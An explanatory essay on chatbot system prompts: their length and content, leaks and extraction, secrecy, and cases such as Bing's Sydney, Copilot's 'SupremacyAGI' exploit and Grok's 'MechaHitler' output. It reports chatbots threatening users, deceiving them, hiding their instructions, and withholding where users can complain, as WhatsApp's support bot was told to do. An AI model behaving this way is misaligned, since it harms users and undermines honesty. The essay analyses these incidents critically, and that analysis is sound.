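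Activation capping did not lower overall performance on four tests covering instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The attacks had originally succeeded at least 65% of the time, and more than a quarter still worked with capping. Lu and colleagues chose the settings using these same tests and attacks, so new ones might give less favourable results. When the researchers replayed the troubling conversations with capping, Qwen stopped encouraging the user's delusions, and Llama recognised the signs of serious distress. But the user's messages stayed the same, and a real person might have responded differently to the new replies.

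Capping also keeps a model near the Assistant, the character Wren would become anyway in a long conversation about tickets. To preserve Wren's dry humour, the garden would need to find a direction for Wren and set a minimum along it, which it could do only if it ran the model itself.

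## Hidden prompts in public chatbots

Wren's hidden prompt has 108 words. System prompts in popular commercial chatbots run from about 2,300 to 27,000 words, according to a spring 2026 Washington Post report that in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»* summarises in Greek. The figures come from prompts collected by Ásgeir Thor Johnson, an Icelandic hobbyist who got the chatbots to reveal them.

Most companies keep their prompts private, so outsiders rely heavily on extracted copies. A model can misquote its prompt or invent part of it, and AI World's *System prompts and what they tell us about the chat* (2026), which compares several companies' prompts, advises some caution about these copies.

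### What the prompts contain

In the table below, the two lengths from 2025 come from the technical publisher O'Reilly, and the length for Claude Fable 5 is an estimate by AI World. The last row covers only the text that Anthropic itself publishes in *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

| System prompt | Length in words |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o4-mini in ChatGPT, 2025 | 2,218 |
| Claude, May 2025 | 16,739 |
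| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | About 25,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, published part, September 2026 | About 4,500 |

Much of the growth in prompt length comes from tools. If a model can save facts about the user, for example, its prompt has to explain which facts to save and how. Anand compared the prompts of five chatbots in *Here are the common elements across system prompts from major LLM chatbots*. All five prompts declared an identity, and four also listed tools and explained how to call them. Some companies still keep their prompts short. AI World names xAI's Grok and Alibaba's Qwen Plus, and suggests speed, cost or simplicity as the reason.

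Tool descriptions also seem to explain why the published Claude prompt is so much shorter than the extracted one. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) describes asking Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending abusive conversations, which the published text doesn't mention. Its reply described the tool's rules and attributed them to a separate block, one of several that the software adds for search, memory and other features. A model's account of its own context isn't fully reliable, but the tool descriptions were also missing from the prompts that Anthropic published in 2025.

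Anthropic writes in the third person, as the garden's developer did in Wren's preamble. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Claude is warm, kind and willing to disagree with people. It swears only if the person asks it to or swears a lot, and then sparingly. It needn't apologise when someone is rude, and it shouldn't become more submissive under abuse. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a later prompt for another model, adds that Claude is intellectually curious and writes the way a knowledgeable person would talk. In both prompts, Anthropic advises caution about sharing personal opinions on contested political topics.

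These lines may describe the trained character more than they create it. Qwen was already cheerful, and it changed little when a prompt described it as an optimist. The narrower rules probably affect what users see more, and they take up far more of the text. They cover topics such as song lyrics, eating disorders, and bullet points in refusals.

The prompt also includes facts about the character's situation. Fable 5.1's reliable knowledge ends in June 2026, and Anthropic uses the prompt to instruct it to answer as a highly informed person from that month would if talking to someone from today. Shanahan and colleagues described a model as playing a truthful person from the past, and Anthropic assigns that role explicitly. In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic explains that the person may have switched models partway through a conversation, so an earlier message where Claude gives a different model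 name may be accurate.

Other companies have written fuller characters. Rickard's *A List of Leaked System Prompts* reproduces the 2023 prompt for My AI, a chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat. It describes a kind, smart and creative friend who almost always replies in a sentence or two and never has negative opinions about politics or religion. If the user suggests meeting, the friend should say it can't be there in person. The developer also told the model not to call itself an AI or reveal that it was pretending to be the user's friend.

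In July 2025, OpenAI used a prompt to turn ChatGPT into a tutor. The company said its study mode ran on instructions it had written with teachers, and Willison printed part of what appears to be the text. It describes an "approachable-yet-dynamic teacher" who finds out what the student knows, gives hints and refuses to do the student's homework.

Even the longest prompts still include sample dialogue. In one exchange in the Fable 5.1 prompt, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude recognises the video game character Sonic, declines to draw him and offers a skateboarding axolotl with a comet's tail instead. When Willison sent the parent's exact request to the real model, it offered the same axolotl in nearly the same words. A close match would be expected with an identical request. A fairer test of how widely the example influences the model would be to request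 banners with other characters and count how many replies offer an axolotl.

Hidden text can also be added after the conversation has started. In a long conversation, Anthropic may append a reminder to the user's message to help Claude keep to its instructions, a deployed version of the remedies for drift described earlier. Because the reminder is in the user's message, a user could type an imitation of it. The prompt therefore includes a warning to be careful with text there that is presented as coming from Anthropic.

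### Prompt edits as quick repairs

Changing a prompt is much faster and cheaper than retraining a model. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, calls one new line a "hot fix", a programmer's term for an urgent repair to a product already in use. The line tells Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Breunig suspects the habit of using them was hard to train out, or someone reported it too late. OpenAI's rule against goblins in Codex was a similar repair.

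A prompt rule that fixes one problem can cause another. Fable 5's prompt strongly discouraged bullet points without giving a reason. Breunig thinks this is partly why the model wrote dense paragraphs of curt points, like lists with the bullets removed. Fable 5.1's prompt relaxes the rule and explains that formatting can feel too formal in a personal chat. Breunig's explanation is plausible, but he didn't compare replies with and without the rule. Comparing Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 wouldn't settle it either, because Anthropic changed the model as well as the prompt.

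Deleted lines are even harder to interpret. Anthropic dropped a passage saying that Claude doesn't want to encourage over-reliance or ask people to keep talking. Breunig suggests that the passage may have made conversations end too abruptly or reduced use of the product. Perhaps training had made it unnecessary. The new prompt still says that Claude shouldn't ask someone to stay once they are ready to leave.

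Comparing published versions can also make an old rule look new. Willison noticed a long section on song lyrics in the Fable 5.1 prompt and connected it to a lawsuit by music publishers that had become public days earlier. But that spring the Post had already quoted an extracted Claude prompt that banned reproducing lyrics. The lawsuit may have led Anthropic to expand the rule, but some form of it was evidently already in a part of Claude's prompt that Anthropic didn't publish.

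### Sydney

In February 2023, the hidden prompt of Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, contained an internal name, Sydney. Microsoft had instructed the model to keep the name secret, according to *The Verge*'s article *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. New York Times columnist Kevin Roose talked to the chatbot for about two hours. According to Understanding AI, it behaved more and more strangely, until it told him that it wanted to hack other computers and encouraged him to leave his wife.

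The secrecy rule doesn't mention hacking or marriage. On the Bayesian account, an instruction to hide one's name might make a character with other secrets more likely, but nobody appears to have tested that. The prompt is also only one of several possible causes. Roose's messages and the model's own increasingly odd replies were also evidence about the kind of scene the model was in, and Bing's training may have left its default character weak.

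Microsoft responded by limiting the number of turns in a chat, which suggests that it blamed the length. Even if the limit worked, though, it wouldn't show that long conversations made each reply worse. Suppose every reply had a fixed 1% chance of being disturbing. The chance of at least one disturbing reply in n turns is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 5% for five turns and 63% for a hundred. A short limit would prevent most incidents even if the character never drifted at all.

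The evidence that the hidden prompt caused Sydney's behaviour is therefore weak. Microsoft could have checked by replaying the conversation many times without the secrecy rule. It could have tested the effect of the chat's length by asking Roose's last questions at the start of a new chat.

### SupremacyAGI

A year later, a Reddit user told Microsoft's Copilot, the successor to the Bing chatbot, that they didn't like its new name, SupremacyAGI, and asked whether they could still call it Copilot. Copilot had no such name. The message also claimed that the law required the user to worship the chatbot, and said that they would feel more comfortable as "equals and friends". In a typical reply, described by Understanding AI, the model insisted on the new name and called itself the user's superior and master. When another user argued, it threatened them with torture and death.

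The user had asked for a friend. The model did not follow that request and based its character on the false claims around it, since an artificial ruler called SupremacyAGI would probably refuse to be anyone's equal. The message is enough to explain this without a hidden instruction because, like a preamble, it gave the model a name, a rank and a relationship to the user.

The causal evidence is better here than for Sydney, because the message spread widely and different people got similar replies to it. The shared replies don't show how often the message had this effect, since people are more likely to share a death threat than a polite correction. One could test the message by sampling a few hundred replies to each of two versions, one with the invented name but not the claim about worship, and one with the claim but not the name.

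Copilot's hidden prompt did not stop it from taking on the character, but this does not mean the prompt caused it to do so. Microsoft called the message an "exploit" and fixed the problem within days. A new line in the prompt, a filter on the message or further training could each explain why Copilot later insisted on being called Copilot.

### Grok

Grok, xAI's chatbot, also replies to posts on the social network X. In July 2025, after a change to its system prompt, it began to produce antisemitic tropes and refer to itself as "MechaHitler". Willison first guessed that the cause was two lines in the published prompt, which instructed Grok to assume that subjective views from the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

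Days later, xAI blamed other instructions, including a line that described Grok as telling it like it is and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The company removed that line, according to in.gr. Willison then found that it didn't appear anywhere in the history of the prompts xAI had published, so anyone studying that history would have been reading the wrong text.

The evidence that a hidden prompt caused the behaviour is stronger here than for Sydney. The behaviour followed an edit, and xAI, which blamed a specific line, had access to the full prompt and the model. But xAI also had a reason to prefer that explanation, since a company can delete a bad line in minutes, while a fault in training would reflect worse on the model. It may have run tests internally, but it doesn't appear to have published counts of such replies with and without the line.

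The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, thought it credulous to blame the prompt alone, arguing that a small edit couldn't push other companies' models into Nazism. That is probably too strong as a general claim. In the tests described earlier, a system prompt alone made Qwen2.5-7B play an evil character, though the prompt contained an explicit instruction to be evil and Phi-4-14B refused it. The instruction in Grok's prompt was only to be willing to offend. If it produced praise of Hitler, the model must already have given such a character a fair amount of probability, so Bicking's point about xAI's training would still hold.

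A related problem then appeared in Grok 4, a newer model. It had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found a viral meme about MechaHitler and answered with that name. The earlier incident, or jokes about it, had become part of another model's context. When users asked what it thought about a subject, Grok 4 sometimes searched for the opinions of Elon Musk, who owns xAI. xAI said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and so looked for those of its company.

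The company dealt with both problems by adding to the prompt that responses must come from Grok's "independent analysis" and that Grok should represent the identity it already knows instead of one it finds in search results. *The instructions behind the machine*, a study of leaked prompts by the company Billions Network, reports that by Grok 4.3 the prompt used the phrase "not partisan, maximally truth-seeking" instead of "politically incorrect". This is a change in the instructions, so measuring Grok's political slant would require a separate test of its answers.

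### Testing a single line

A convincing test would remove only one line and keep the model, the questions and the surrounding text the same. It would also need many samples, because a model's answers vary even when nothing has changed. The Post's article let readers edit hidden rules and watch the answer change. This is a good demonstration, but a reader can't tell from one answer whether the change came from the edit or from chance.

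Suppose an offensive reply occurs at rate p₁ with the line and p₀ without it. If the tester collects n replies in each condition, the standard error of the difference is

√[ (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)) / n ]

If the true failure rates in two conditions are 2% and 0.5%, the difference is 1.5 percentage points. With 100 replies in each condition, the standard error of that difference is about 1.6 points, larger than the difference itself. With 1,000 replies in each, it falls to about 0.5 points, a third of the difference. Studying rare failures therefore requires many replies. A public chatbot can produce many such failures in a day because so many people use it.

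Removing a line also shortens the prompt, so a careful tester would try replacing it with a harmless line of similar length. xAI blamed several instructions, and if two lines each encourage the same behaviour, removing one may have no visible effect because the other is enough. The tester would need to remove them separately and together. Running the same prompts on another company's model would address Bicking's objection by showing how much the behaviour depends on the model.

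For Grok, the replies should also include the posts and search results that were in the model's context at the time, which probably only xAI has in full. Outsiders could run a better test on Claude, because Anthropic says that updates to the system prompt in its apps don't apply to the API. A researcher could supply the published prompt through the API and compare a thousand answers generated with and without the old rule about bullet points. The test would lack the tool instructions, but it would be far more informative than comparing two versions of the product.

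Even a developer interface may not give full control over the prompt. Willison used OpenAI's to ask GPT-5 for the date without supplying a system prompt, and it answered correctly. When he added an instruction to speak French, it gave the date in French. OpenAI was evidently adding its own text before his.

Informal evidence shows that removing instructions can matter. In *Some 2025 LLM System Prompts*, Gwern describes a user who complained that Claude models couldn't do even the simplest copyediting. The cause was an old system prompt for ChatGPT. Breunig cites a similar case: Mike Taylor deleted much of his instructions for making slides and got much better results from Fable. In both cases, people had been ready to blame the model for a fault in its instructions.

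### The case for secrecy and the case against

Companies have a commercial reason to hide their prompts. Study mode shows that a few paragraphs of instructions can become a product feature, and a competitor who obtains them can copy much of that feature. In their work on obfuscating prompts, Pape and colleagues compare a system prompt to a software product's source code.

Publishing a safety rule may also help people get around it. Anthropic uses similar reasoning in its published prompt, where it instructs Claude to state the principle behind a child safety refusal but not which details prompted it, since that would teach people how to reword the request. The need for quick fixes is a weaker reason for secrecy. A developer can change a public prompt just as quickly as a private one, although the public will see any hurried or embarrassing edits.

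Users have extracted hidden prompts from most of the major chatbots, so keeping a prompt secret mainly hides it from people who don't try to extract it.

Critics object that users can't tell whether an answer reflects the model's own tendencies or a choice by the developer. A recent case involves WhatsApp's support chatbot. RBC-Ukraine's *Скандальный слив кода*, relaying an October 2026 Wired report, says an analyst found 102 hidden blocks of instructions on about 80 WhatsApp help pages. One told the chatbot not to recommend contacting any data protection authority or regulator. Another told it not to cite privacy laws, even when a user asked about them directly.

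People in the European Union have a legal right to complain to their data protection authority, but someone who asked the chatbot where to complain could easily have concluded that it didn't know or that there was nowhere to go. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, said it wanted the chatbot to explain WhatsApp's features and not give legal advice. That is a good reason not to interpret the law, but it hardly justifies withholding the name of a regulator. Meta also said that an error had exposed the instructions, and it removed them from the pages after Wired asked about them.

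In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) analysed 1,309 real system prompts and surveyed users' views of them. They found that 89% of participants wanted more transparency about system prompts and 79% wanted some control over them. Wanting transparency takes no effort, so the figures don't show how many people would read 25,000 words of instructions. Their research centre, RC Trust, summarises the results in *Understanding the secret commands behind AI* (2026).

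### Declining to reveal a prompt and denying it

When a chatbot says it can't share its instructions, the user learns that they exist and can allow for them or ask elsewhere. If it falsely says it has none, the user may mistake a developer's rule for the model's honest judgement. Commercial secrecy doesn't require this denial, because declining to share the prompt already protects its full text.

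One user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of Grok, refused to show its prompt but confirmed that the prompt told it not to. Willison later added that a display fault might explain the refusal, and the confirmation may have been a guess. Still, it is acceptable for a chatbot to withhold its prompt while admitting that it was told to. Snap's instruction not to reveal that My AI was pretending to be a friend is harder to defend, because it concealed the nature of the relationship as well as the wording of the prompt.

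Training affects whether a chatbot admits to having a system prompt, and OpenAI's early work on ranking instructions could teach a model to deny having one. More recently, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its other recent models, and more often followed system prompts that asked it to assert claims it knew to be false. A developer's instruction to deny having a system prompt would be one such request.

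### What companies disclose

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight companies in November 2025. Anthropic had published the prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024 and had committed to recording changes to them. xAI was publishing prompts for Grok. The institute found no such transparency for the leading systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

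xAI made its commitment in May 2025, after what it called an unauthorised change to the prompt led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations on X. It promised to publish Grok's prompts from then on, and xAI keeps a public repository for both the chat assistant and the account that replies on X. The missing line in July came only two months after that promise. Willison recommended that xAI's software update the repository automatically whenever the company deployed a new prompt, because the manual process had clearly failed.

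Anthropic's record is more detailed, and its dated versions let readers compare one model's prompt with the next. It doesn't cover Claude Code or Cowork, two products in which Claude carries out longer tasks. It also leaves out the blocks that the software adds for tools.

Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for AI agree to write a document called the Model Report. In it, they provide the system prompt and describe how they intend the model to behave, including which instructions it should prioritise and which topics it should refuse. The measure that sets out this duty doesn't require them to show the prompt to the public.
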